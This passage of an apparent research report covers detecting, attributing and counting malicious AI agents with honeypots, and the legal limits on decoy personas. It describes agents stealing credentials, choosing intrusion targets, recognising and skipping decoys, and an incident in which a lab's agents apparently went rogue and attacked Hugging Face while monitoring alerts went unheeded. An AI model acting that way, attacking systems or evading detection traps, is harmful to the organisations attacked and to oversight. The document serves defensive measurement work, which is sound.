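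What an agent does with a key might help to show whether it is malicious. If a fake statistics service had a broken download page and a database key in a nearby file, an agent on a research errand might take the key, fetch one table and leave. A thief's agent would be more likely to copy the whole database or try the key on other services, as hrbrmstr's visitor did. This is untested, and a spy's agent sent for only one table would look innocent.

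Researchers who count malicious AI agents should therefore state whether "malicious" describes the agent's conduct or its operator. Decoys provide much better evidence about conduct than about the operator.

### Seeing the operator's instructions

Model providers receive their customers' instructions, which is evidence that decoys usually lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group in Hunan, China. The company identified two members as computer science undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. A decoy that recorded only the group's attacks could hardly have shown this.

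These records can show the operator's intentions much more clearly, though people don't always fit one category. One extortionist claimed he had also collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into. A decoy owner who learned that he was a registered bug hunter might have dismissed him as harmless.

Anthropic also warns that a sophisticated attack no longer indicates a sophisticated attacker. Investigators used to suspect a government when an intrusion required a large, skilled team, but individuals can now run such campaigns with AI agents. Decoy owners should be just as careful about inferring an operator's resources from a visiting agent's skill.

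Providers' reports are a poor basis for counting, however. Anthropic says the cases it reports "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable ones. Its broader analysis covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but includes only those with enough detail to study the attackers' methods. The analysis presumably underrepresents attackers who did little before being banned.

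Each provider also sees only part of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. An earlier edition (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, no provider receives the prompts.

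Stolen keys to AI services can also mislead providers about who the operator is, because the provider logs the activity under the company that owns the key. Anthropic found a political hacker who had worked this way for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. The thefts that hrbrmstr's decoys recorded could therefore lead to attacks that providers struggle to attribute.

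Even an agent's operator may not know what the agent has done. Hugging Face suspected from its own investigation that an AI agent had attacked it, and said so about a week before OpenAI took responsibility, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about its agents weeks earlier, but staff hadn't realized the alerts were important.

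### Logs that an attacker left open

Sometimes investigators get hold of the attacker's own records. In the Unit 42 case described earlier, the attacker used DeepSeek in Hermes Agent and controlled the agent through Telegram. One of his messages led the agent to start a file server, which it ran from his home directory, exposing everything there, including attack tools, lists of targets and logs of the agent's work.

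Those logs show an agent choosing its own targets. In a session on 7 May 2026, it found 84 servers running Langflow and one with a vulnerable version, but the attack needed settings that the server didn't have. The agent then compared ten families of software and chose n8n. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 Chinese installations, checked roughly 40 and found three vulnerable ones. It failed again because the forms it needed to attack required a login.

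The operator did better by hand, using ordinary scripts to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers. A decoy could have received visits from both him and his agent, and a researcher who linked them might have wrongly attributed the successful attacks to the AI.

Exposed logs are also incomplete. Unit 42 recovered only the operator's opening instruction for that session, so it couldn't tell whether he had stepped in later. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex without letting it save conversations, and had deleted a list of targets before the investigators found the logs. Such cases also depend on a mistake, which the agent made here even though its operator was fairly careful.

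Unit 42 relied on his habits outside the attack to identify him. His activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, including a program that collected news of software flaws, supported its view that he was a self-described security researcher in Zhuhai, China.

### Checking one record against another

The evidence about who operates an agent varies in strength, from an operator's admission to similar behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged its role in the Australian case. In the Data USA case, the targets, tactics and timing match those of agents already known to be OpenAI's. At Library and Archives Canada, the only evidence is the tactics. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests there, 13 of which contained attacks, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI even though they resembled its agents' earlier behaviour. A honeypot report could also grade the evidence for each attribution instead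 of only naming an operator.

Combining records from different observers can move a case up this scale, because they have different gaps.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Requests, commands and attempts to use the bait | The operator's instructions, attacks on real targets |
| Model provider's records | Prompts, replies and account details | Other companies' models, private copies, the real user of a stolen key |
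| Exposed attacker logs | Tools, instructions and lists of targets | Anything the attacker deleted or never saved |
| Records of a go-between service | Requests sent through it | Private scans and direct connections |

Credentials are particularly useful for connecting these records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. An OpenAI server name and an account the agents had used also appeared in both investigations. Together, these matches showed that the companies were investigating the same incident.

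A canary token would work even better, since the decoy can give each visitor a different one. A honeypot owner could send the stolen tokens to model providers and ask whether any had appeared in a customer's conversations. A match would show that the token had reached an LLM. The surrounding messages might then show whether an agent had taken it by itself, what its operator had asked for, or whether a person had pasted a stolen file into a chatbot.

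If no provider found the token, that would rule out very little, because the thief might have used a script, a private copy of a model or a provider that didn't take part in the search.

Providers could also share their own findings with honeypot owners. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign, which gives some independent support to Unit 42's description of the attacker. If a provider reported when and from where a banned agent had been attacking, the owners could look for visits that their tests had missed.

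Lists of targets would be useful for the same reason. If a decoy's address appeared in logs like the ones Unit 42 found, the researchers would know whether the agent or its operator had made each visit, and could check their labels against real attacks, which laboratory tests and volunteers can't provide. The attacker in Unit 42's case tried to exploit more than 460 targets, so even one such set of logs might contain a few decoys.

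## From counts to rates: sampling bias and its remedies

A honeypot's log gives a count of suspected AI agents, but that is not yet an estimate of how many agents there are, or how common they are among attackers. Let *N* be the number of malicious AI agents at work over some period, *m* the chance that one of them meets the decoy, *e* the chance that an agent that meets it engages for long enough to be tested, and *r* the chance that researchers recognize an engaged agent as an AI. The expected number of correct detections is

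*N* × *m* × *e* × *r*.

Suppose that 10,000 agents are active, 2% of them encounter the decoy, 25% of those engage with it, and researchers recognize 40% of those that engage. The count will be about 20. If those percentages rise to 2.5%, 32% and 50% the next year, the count will double to about 40, even though the number of agents is unchanged and no percentage rose by more than 28% of its earlier value. The log would look the same if the number of agents had doubled and the percentages had stayed constant.

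### Meeting the decoy

The chance that an attacker reaches a honeypot can change for reasons unrelated to the attacker. *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023) describes a honeypot on a university network that recorded no large scans while a firewall shielded it. When someone misconfigured the firewall one December, the honeypot recorded 46,328 attacks in three days. The number fell again after an administrator fixed the mistake.

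Visitor counts also depend on the number of working decoys. Thomas, Clayton and Beresford (2017), in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, describe a network of decoys whose size varied from day to day. The number of visitors scanning for internet telephone systems seemed to rise and fall over the years, but this was largely because the number of working decoys did. The daily counts of these visitors and of working decoys had a correlation of 0.6.

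Even decoys that look identical attract different visitors. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys for 84 days, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The decoys imitated Ollama, a program for running LLMs on one's own machine. About 1,400 addresses contacted each cloud decoy, while 717 and 866 contacted the university ones. Of the 2,793 addresses they recorded, 65% contacted only one decoy and 8% contacted all four.

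Publicity affects which attackers find a decoy. Reworr and Volkov listed their server on the search engines Shodan and Censys. Thomas and colleagues kept their decoys from answering Shodan or known research scanners, because those scans distorted their results. They therefore recorded only attackers who did their own scanning. This choice alone could explain a difference between two such projects' counts.

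### Engaging with it

Which visitors stay depends on the bait. The San Diego team put its lonely, trusting Chatterbox personas on Truth Social and Bluesky because scammers had been active there in pilot tests. That was sensible for collecting conversations, but the number of scammers who contacted these personas is not a valid estimate of how many would contact an average user of an average social network.

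Some visitors leave because they suspect a trap. As described earlier, agents get much better at spotting decoys when their instructions list the clues. Pasquini and colleagues also cite a system by Xie and colleagues that lets attacking agents skip machines they suspect are decoys. If one large operator adopted such a system, the count could suddenly halve even if just as many agents were still active.

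In *A Data-driven View on Methods to Detect Reflective Amplification DDoS Attacks Using Honeypots*, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) warn of a similar problem with websites that sell attacks. A few of these sites carry out a large share of the attacks, so a drop in the count may only mean that one of them has stopped using the decoys.

Even visitors who stay for a while may leave before the test. In a three-week field trial by Guan and colleagues, described by Bridges and colleagues, attackers other than scanners gave an average of 2.96 commands to Cowrie and 5.83 to the best LLM-based decoy. A test at the fifth command would reach far more visitors on the LLM-based decoy. Laboratory agents in *Honeyval* also had interactions about 2.6 times as long with LLM-based decoys as with one that followed fixed rules. A team that replaced Cowrie with an LLM-based decoy halfway through a study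 could therefore detect more agents even if no more had visited.

### From 4,725 strangers to 568 conversations

Chatterbox shows how much selection can happen after a stranger makes contact. The rows below count accounts at first and conversations later.

| Stage | Number | What decided who got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that contacted a persona | 4,725 | Platform, persona, scammers' choice of victim |
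| Accounts in conversation | 568 | A reviewer's choice, the stranger's reply |
| Conversations in the platform analysis | 765 | A minimum of ten turns |
| Conversations that moved to WhatsApp | 254 | Scammer's request, reviewer's approval, a free WhatsApp account |
| Conversations with hard evidence of fraud | about 129 | How long the scammer stayed |

The biggest loss came at the start, when only 12% of the accounts entered a conversation. Reviewers chose whom to greet and could see each sender's username and profile picture. Spokoyny and colleagues don't report how many of the other 4,157 accounts the reviewers ignored and how many didn't reply to the greeting.

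This matters a lot for estimating how many of the strangers were AI agents. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 4,725 were, or about 236. If agents were as likely as people to end up in conversation, about 28 of the 568 would be agents (5%). If they were half as likely, perhaps because reviewers found their openings dull, about 15 would be (2.6%). If they were twice as likely, about 54 would be (9.5%).

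The ten-turn minimum could shift the AI share again. If 90% of agents and 60% of people lasted ten turns, a 5% AI share among accounts in conversation would become about 7% among those researchers analysed. Some conversations also ended early for practical reasons, and many of the shortest took place before every persona had a WhatsApp account to move to. The team wanted to study scammers' methods, not count AI agents, so none of this was a mistake.

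A team that wanted to count malicious agents could answer a random sample of the strangers who message its honeypot. Before sampling, reviewers could remove anyone who was obviously harmless and record how many they removed. If the team answered some kinds of message more often than others, it could correct for this by weighting each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose 1,000 strangers write to a honeypot, 200 with a link in the first message and 800 without. The team answers half of the first group and one in eight of the second, which gives 100 conversations from each. It finds 20 agents in the first group and five in the second. The unweighted share of agents is 25 in 200, or 12.5%. Weighting each agent by the inverse of its group's sampling rate gives an estimate of 20 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 80 agents among the 1,000 strangers, or 8%.

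Conversations that end early are harder to correct for because nobody knows what the visitors who left would have done. It helps to test everyone at the same early point, such as the third reply, and to report how many left before it. If 500 conversations begin, 300 reach the test and 15 of those involve agents, the share is 5% among those tested. Among all 500, the share could be anywhere from 3%, if nobody who left early was an agent, to 43%, if they all were. Better evidence about the early leavers would narrow that range, but a larger sample with the same dropout rate wouldn't.

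### What to count

A request is a single message to a decoy, and a session may contain thousands of requests. One internet address can produce many sessions, and one operator can use many addresses. Totals can therefore differ enormously depending on the unit counted.

| Data | Larger count | Smaller count |
|---|---|---|
| Elzer and colleagues, all traffic | 290,887 requests | 2,793 addresses |
| Elzer and colleagues, attempts to download a model | 3,832 requests | 45 addresses |
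| Nawrocki and colleagues, three months of attacks | 4.4 to 30.3 million attacks | 531,000 to 654,000 victims |
| Spokoyny and colleagues | 765 conversations | 568 accounts |

The counts of 4.4 to 30.3 million attacks come from one dataset. For the lower counts, packets that reached different decoys were grouped into one attack if they concerned the same victim, while for the higher counts they were counted separately for each decoy. The counting rules also differ in how many packets make an attack and how long a pause ends it. The number of victims varied by less than a quarter across these rules, so it is a much better basis for comparing studies.

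In the Ollama data, half of the addresses that contacted each decoy sent it at most two or three requests, but one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total for all decoys. The two simplest decoys, which gave everyone the same fixed answers, received about 203,000 requests. The two that adapted their answers received about 88,000, although slightly more addresses contacted them. Anyone counting only requests would have concluded that attackers much preferred the simpler decoys.

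The number of sessions also depends on how a session is defined. Elzer and colleagues grouped requests into one session if they came from the same address with the same software label and had no gap longer than 30 minutes between them. This rule is reasonable for ordinary visitors, but it could have counted the credential thief described earlier as hundreds of sessions, because the thief's script used up to 473 false labels in a run.

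Researchers usually want to count operators, but counting addresses can give too high or too low a number, because one operator can rent hundreds of addresses and hundreds of people can share one. Researchers therefore have to infer operators from shared payment accounts, stolen keys or habits. Even the Chatterbox accounts don't correspond one to one with operators, since one person may run several accounts and several workers may share one.

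Researchers can therefore infer little about the number of attackers from attempt totals in the millions. If 99 operators make 100 attempts each and one makes a million, the loss of that one operator cuts attempts by 99% but operators by only 1%. Researchers should report counts in every unit they can and calculate the AI share separately for each.

### Correcting for a fallible test

Suppose a test labels 5% of visitors as AI agents. The true share depends on the test's sensitivity, the proportion of agents it labels correctly, and its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Written for shares instead of counts, the formula used earlier for Palisade's decoy is

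observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed share of 5% becomes (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Among 1,000 visitors, that means about 26 agents. The test correctly labels about 21 of them as agents, but it also mislabels 3% of the other 974 visitors, or about 29. More than half of the 50 labels are therefore wrong, although the corrected share is right on average. The formula doesn't show which labels are wrong, so the 50 records together are not a reliable basis for describing how agents behave.

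The result is very sensitive to specificity when agents are rare. With a specificity of 0.99, the same 5% would imply a true share of 5.1%. With 0.95, it would imply zero, because false alarms alone would account for every label. A team that knows only that its specificity is between 0.95 and 0.99 can therefore conclude only that the true share is between zero and 5.1%.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 1,000 independent visitors and exactly known error rates, the 95% range around the 2.6% estimate would be about 0.8% to 4.4%. The formula can also give a negative estimate if the observed share is below the false positive rate, which usually means that there are too few agents for the test to measure or that the specificity is higher than the team thought.

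Error rates from one decoy may not apply to another. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, agents gave some model name in 99% of runs on the MCP trap but only 87% on the login trap. A test that treated any model name as a sign of an AI would therefore have been more sensitive on the MCP trap, even with the same set of models. Such a test could also produce false positives, which would lower its specificity, because a script can send a model's name too.

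### Estimating the operators nobody recorded

Correcting test errors helps only with visitors who reached the decoy. To estimate how many others there are, researchers can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample and estimate the total population from the share that are marked.

Two separate sets of decoys can take the place of the two catches. Say that one set records 40 operators, the other records 30, and 12 appear in both. The first set recorded 12 of the second set's 30 operators, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all operators, its 40 operators imply a total of 100. In general,

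estimated total = (operators in set A × operators in set B) / operators in both.

The two sets recorded 58 different operators between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 42. In this example, Thomas and colleagues' formula for the standard error multiplies the estimate by the square root of 1/40 + 1/30 + 1/12, which gives about 38. Even if every assumption holds, then, the true total could easily be 60 or 170.

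The method assumes that being recorded by one set doesn't change an operator's chance of being recorded by the other, that all operators are equally likely to be recorded, that none start or stop in the meantime, and that researchers can tell when two visits come from the same operator. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Problem | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
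| Both sets attract the same kind of operator | Too large | Too low |
| Some operators are much easier to attract than others | Too large | Too low |
| Operators who met one set learn to avoid the other | Too small | Too high |
| Operators start or stop between the two samples | Too small | Too high |
| Researchers fail to match visits by the same operator | Too small | Too high |
| Researchers match visits by different operators | Too large | Too low |

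These errors can be large. In the example, the estimate would fall from 100 to 60 if the overlap were 20 instead of 12, and rise to 200 if it were 6.

The two simple Ollama decoys together recorded 1,799 addresses, and the two adaptive ones recorded 1,859. The four decoys recorded 2,793 distinct addresses in total, so 865 must have appeared in both pairs, and the formula gives an estimate of about 3,900. This is probably too low, because both pairs had one decoy in the same cloud and one on the same university network. The estimate also includes the addresses of harmless scanners and does not measure how many AI agents there were.

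### Why agreement between decoys isn't enough

Capture-recapture has had a tough test in research on amplification attacks. The attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers flood the victim with much larger replies. Honeypots can pose as such servers and record the attacker's targets.

Thomas and colleagues ran a median of 65 decoys of this kind for 1,010 days. They split the decoys into two groups and put the sixteen with neighbouring addresses in the same group, to keep the two as independent as possible. They estimated that their network recorded between 85.1% and 96.6% of attacks, depending on the protocol the attackers abused.

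Leaked records from websites that sold attacks made it possible to check these estimates. The decoys had recorded 91% of the attacks that one site, Vdos, made using NTP, the protocol that computers use to set their clocks, but only 2% of those it made using DNS, the internet's address book. The average estimate for DNS had been 85%, although on many days the method gave a low estimate, or none because there was too little data. For another site, the decoys had recorded 14% of NTP attacks and 1% of DNS attacks, so coverage of the same protocol could differ greatly between operators.

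Nawrocki and colleagues compared three months of data from the same honeypot network with attacks that a large security company had recorded against its customers. The honeypots recorded at most 11% of those attacks for any protocol. A looser definition of an attack would hardly have raised that share, because in most cases the honeypots received no packets connected with the victim.

*The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) reports that just five of the decoys recorded 99.5% of the DNS victims known to the whole network. Because all the decoys can miss the same attackers, such agreement doesn't show that a network is recording nearly everything, though researchers had often taken it as evidence of this. Adding more decoys, or comparing one group with another, reveals nothing about the attackers they all miss.

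AI agents would raise the same problem. If two sets of open MCP servers recorded almost the same operators, capture-recapture would suggest that the servers had missed few others. But an operator whose agents only attack hospitals by email could not appear in either set. The estimate covers only operators who might plausibly have visited, so researchers should describe it as the number of operators attacking that kind of server.

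Other failures are less obvious. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) examined how well somebody who controlled part of the anonymity network Tor could use the same formula to estimate a site's number of visitors. The estimates were reasonable for small groups of visitors but far off when the group made up 1% of all users. Researchers would be wise to test the method on a simulated population of known size before using it on attackers.

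### When a decoy finds nothing

A month without detections still puts an upper limit on the share of sessions that come from agents. If that share is *p* and the test never misses an agent, the chance of no detections in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the same 95% upper limit as for false alarms earlier. With no detections in 600 sessions, agents probably account for less than 0.5% of such sessions.

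If the test misses some agents, the limit rises to about 3 / (*n* × sensitivity). For 600 sessions, a test that catches 80% of agents gives a limit of 0.6%. If it catches only 5%, because most agents ignore the planted text, the limit is 10% and an empty log is only weak evidence that agents are rare.

The sessions also have to be independent, because repeated visits from a few scripts can make a null result look far stronger than it is. If the 600 came from 30 operators who each reused the same software, they would be closer to 30 observations than to 600, and the limit would again be about 10%.

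### A standing measurement

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. A programme meant to measure AI agents over several years would need a fixed panel of decoys that keep the same bait, publicity, detection rule and, where possible, locations. The choice of decoys matters because no small group is a neutral sample. When Nawrocki and colleagues drew decoys from their network in 30,000 random orders, the first 20 recorded between 39% and 95% of the NTP victims that the whole network recorded. A fixed panel would not remove this bias, but might keep it stable enough to show a trend.

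Attackers may learn to recognize a fixed panel of decoys. The programme could therefore put a few new decoys online every month, with the same bait at new addresses, and retire them a month later. If detections decline on the old decoys but not on the new ones, attackers have probably learned to avoid the old ones. An equal decline on both may mean that there are fewer agents, or that agents have got better at recognizing this design or hiding from the test.

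Bait should vary at random between visitors. Suppose half a panel's visitors see files labelled as salaries first and research plans second, and the other half see the reverse order. Visitors that simply open the first file will choose salaries half the time, and a real preference will shift that share. The system should assign bait by address or suspected operator, not by request, so that one visitor doesn't see both versions. The results would describe the preferences only of agents that visited the panel.

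Regular tests with the programme's own agents, as suggested earlier for Palisade's decoy, would show what share of visiting agents the panel detects. Some of these agents should have instructions to avoid honeypots. The people who label the logs shouldn't know which visits are tests.

If the honeypots recognized 140 of 200 test agents, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% range of about 64% to 76%. The rate could vary widely between agents, so the programme should also report it for each model and harness. It would also need test visits from people and ordinary scripts to measure false positives.

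Sending an agent straight to a decoy doesn't show how likely a real attacker's agent is to find it. Researchers could learn a little more by giving their agents only a goal, such as finding an open MCP server, in a controlled network that contained both decoys and ordinary machines. In studies of amplification attacks, researchers measured the whole path from the attack seller's choice of servers to the honeypot's log by buying attacks on their own systems. Honeypots recorded only about 40% of the purchased attacks that used DNS, according to Nawrocki and colleagues.

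Finally, researchers should publish the denominators in each report. For a server, these include the number of decoys online each day and the numbers of visitors, of visitors who reached the test, and of visitors the test labelled as agents, along with the rules for grouping requests into sessions and operators. For a chat decoy, researchers should also report how many strangers were ignored by reviewers, how many received a greeting and how many replied. These figures are easy to record at the time but cannot be reconstructed later from a total of detected agents.

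The table shows what such a programme could estimate.

| Quantity | Could the programme estimate it? |
|---|---|
| Trend in the number of agents visiting the panel | Yes, if the test agents resemble the visitors |
| AI share of the panel's visitors | Yes, after correcting for test errors |
| Bait that visiting agents prefer | Yes |
| Number of operators attacking this kind of server | Roughly, with a risk of large error |
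| Number of malicious AI agents in the world | No |
| Number of agents aimed at chosen targets | No |

No correction in this section works for agents sent against chosen targets. Reworr and Volkov list attackers of more secure or closed-off systems among those their decoy misses. An agent sent against one particular bank has almost no chance of meeting a decoy elsewhere. If *m* is zero, the expected count is zero however many such agents exist.

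Decoys inside the target's own network could catch some of them, just as Grafana Labs caught an intruder with a fake cloud key. To turn such alarms into a rate, researchers would need a random sample of companies willing to plant similar decoys and report every alarm, including those their own staff set off. If 300 companies had no intruder alarms in a year, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of 1% on the share of companies that such intruders entered, provided every intruder touched a decoy. If only half of the intruders did, the limit would be 2%.

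## Legal limits

A panel of decoys like this would deceive and record strangers, many of them in other countries, for years. In *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically* (2008), Burstein concluded that US law prohibits little of what security researchers do outright, and that the main difficulty is working out which of many statutes apply. That is still broadly true, but the European Union has since added a rule about AI systems that pass as people, which matters a lot for conversational honeypots.

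### Entrapment

Entrapment is a defence in which a defendant argues that the state persuaded him to commit the offence. According to eWeek, an attacker cannot sue an organisation for entrapment, although many organisations worry about this.

A decoy that only waits doesn't persuade anyone. *Confusion About Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2009) compares it to a locked car that police leave in a car park and film. The thief has to choose the car, break the lock and drive off. A persona is less passive. If it tells a hesitant stranger that it has savings and doesn't know where to invest them, a defence lawyer could at least argue that it encouraged the crime.

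In US federal courts, the entrapment defence applies if the government induced the crime and the defendant wasn't already inclined to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for ordering child sexual abuse material because government agents had been writing to him under false names for more than two years. A defendant could not normally use this defence if a private researcher had done the same.

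English courts also focus on the state. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords described entrapment as a "misuse of state power" for which judges can stop a prosecution. *R v TL* (2018) tested whether this protects people caught by private decoys. A member of an internet vigilante group had gathered the evidence, and the trial judge stopped the case. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge hadn't distinguished a private citizen from an agent of the state, according to an Oxford University Press textbook update (2018). Stark notes in *Non-state Entrapment* that courts can still stop a case because of private inducement, but argues that the test for doing so is too strict.

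Working with police changes the researchers' legal position. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the US Supreme Court held the government responsible even though an informer, not an officer, had persuaded the defendant to commit the crime. If officers choose whom a persona talks to, or ask the team to keep a conversation going, a court may treat the researchers as agents of the state. UK law may also require official authorisation for anyone who secretly builds a relationship with a suspect on the police's behalf.

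Giving police a finished transcript is safer. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sutherland v Her Majesty's Advocate* (2020), a man had sent sexual messages to an adult posing as a 13-year-old boy. He argued that the decoy had needed authorisation and that using the messages as evidence violated his right to privacy. The court unanimously allowed the evidence, although "paedophile hunter" groups work without police authorisation, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court rules there is no right to privacy against "paedophile hunters"* (2020). Part of the court's reasoning was specific to sexual messages to children, but it also held that he could not reasonably expect the recipient to keep the messages private. That second reason seems to apply equally to a scammer.

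If the visitor is an AI agent, only its operator can stand trial. An operator who had already told the agent to steal credentials would struggle to argue that a decoy gave him the idea. If the agent responded to the decoy while doing a harmless task, the operator could argue that he never intended a crime, which may be a better defence than entrapment.

### Recording visitors in the United States

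Recording is a more serious concern. The main section of the US Wiretap Act, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2023), makes it a crime to intercept the contents of a communication, punishable by up to five years in prison. Victims can also sue. Burstein points out that the Act has no exception for research.

However, a private person may record a communication if he is a party to it or one of the parties consents, unless he does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. This exception suits conversational honeypots because the stranger addresses his messages to the decoy. The owner of an ordinary high-interaction honeypot has a weaker claim to be a party. An intruder may use the machine to chat with an accomplice or attack somebody else, as Berferd did from Cheswick's Jail, and those messages aren't addressed to the owner.

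The Act also lets a network's staff intercept messages when necessary to protect the network's rights or property. Burstein reports that Salgado, in *Know Your Enemy*, found the legal risk lowest for honeypots that are part of a working network. This may be because a standalone decoy has little to protect.

Another exception, which Congress added in 2001, allows only investigators acting with official authority to collect the communications of a "computer trespasser". They need the computer owner's permission, a lawful investigation and reasonable grounds to think the messages are relevant to it, and they may not collect anyone else's messages. The definition published by govinfo covers only people who enter without authorization, so it fits a visitor who guesses a password better than one who connects to an MCP server that accepts everybody.

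Some states are stricter. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) to a company whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californians. Phone calls carry more risk than text chats, because both people in a chat know that the app keeps a copy. A decoy can announce that it is recording, but this may drive callers away, as a similar notice seems to have done in Altwlkany and colleagues' study.

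Separate laws cover addressing data, such as the numbers callers display and visitors' network addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice applies the federal law, the Pen/Trap statute, to computer networks as well as telephones. Californians have used their state's version to sue websites for tracking them. In 2026 the governor signed SB 690, which limits these private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) notes that people can still sue under the state's wiretapping and eavesdropping rules, which plaintiffs often invoke against chat tools.

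### Addresses and transcripts in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including someone who is committing a crime. It applies to a university in the EU even if the person is in Myanmar and the server is in Virginia.

An IP address often counts as personal data. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dynamic IP address is personal data if the website's owner has a legal way to find out who was using it. The court gave the example of a cyberattack, after which the owner can go to the authorities. Honeypots are built to record attacks, so their logs probably contain personal data.

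The GDPR protects people, so an agent has no rights over its own messages. But a researcher usually can't be sure that no person wrote or edited them, and even a fully automated agent may reveal its operator's name or payment account, or data about victims. Agents sent Amazon's decoys their memory of criminal campaigns, which could easily have included stolen records.

A team needs a legal basis for collecting this data. A private company would probably rely on its legitimate interest in network security, and a public university on its public-interest research task. Romance transcripts need extra care because they can reveal someone's health or sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The GDPR also restricts records of criminal offences, so labelling a named person a "scammer" may require a specific basis in national law.

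The GDPR's duty to tell people that their data is being collected is the hardest one for a decoy to meet. Researchers who obtain data from a third party can skip the notice if giving it would be impossible or would seriously damage the research. The GDPR has no such general exception for data collected directly from the person, as a decoy does. National laws can relax the duty for academic expression, but they vary by country, so a team should settle this with its data protection officer before sending the first message. A public web page that describes the project without identifying the decoys would help, but might not satisfy the duty.

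### Whether a persona must admit that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction. A team that builds a persona for its own use is normally its provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Smaller companies face the lower of the two.

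The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July the Commission approved only their content. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

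A persona that had to follow this rule would be almost useless as a decoy. The Commission also expects an AI system to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks, and most of Chatterbox's scammers asked a question to test whether the persona was real.

Academic teams can probably rely on an exclusion for AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of researchers who test whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. The word "solely" could be a problem for studies that also help to fight fraud. Acharya and colleagues, for example, reported the accounts they found to X and PayPal, which used the information against fraud. Reporting crimes found during a study is probably compatible with a research purpose, but keeping a persona running mainly to supply a bank's block list probably is not.

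A company without a research purpose has fewer options. One exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, and the Commission's examples include an "AI-undercover agent". The Commission extends this exception to public authorities other than the police, but doesn't mention private companies acting on their own. A company could instead have a person properly review and send every message, which takes the exchange outside the rule. The possibility of human review isn't enough. The email system that Siadati and colleagues studied might fall outside the rule on this basis, but Chatterbox sent many replies unreviewed and would probably need the research exclusion.

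| Decoy | Does the duty to disclose probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Login server with a fixed planted question | No, because an AI system doesn't write the replies |
| LLM imitating a server that only agents use | No, because no person receives the replies |
| The same server when a human intruder visits | Unclear |
| LLM persona used solely for research | No |
| Company's persona that replies by itself | Yes |
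| Company's persona whose messages a person reviews and sends | No |
| Persona that the law authorises for a criminal investigation | No |

The duty in the second and third rows depends on whether the visitor is a person, which is often what the company is using the decoy to find out. A company that can't tell should assume that some visitors are people.

Outside research, software that generates selfies must give them a machine-readable mark showing that they are artificial. Providers of generators in use before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A scammer's agent could detect the decoy by checking for this mark.

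Article 50 also requires visitors' agents that might write to people to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. Criminals will ignore this rule, but if honest developers' agents routinely comply, researchers could exclude many harmless visitors without further tests.

California's bot law is much narrower. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits misleading someone in California about a bot's artificial identity only if the aim is to deceive the person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Jason was used for neither purpose. A fake customer like LURE comes closer because it encourages someone to sell, although it is not meant to buy anything. AB 410, a bill to change this law, has been stuck in committee since August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025). Other California laws signed in 2026 require disclosure from large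 businesses' customer service chatbots and bar companion chatbots from telling children that they are human. Neither requirement seems aimed at decoys, but a persona should still end any conversation with someone who appears to be a child.

### Fake accounts and borrowed names

Social networks commonly forbid fake identities and unapproved automation, so a persona may break a platform's terms simply by existing. The platform usually responds by closing the account, which can spoil a study of slow scams, in which the payment details come late.

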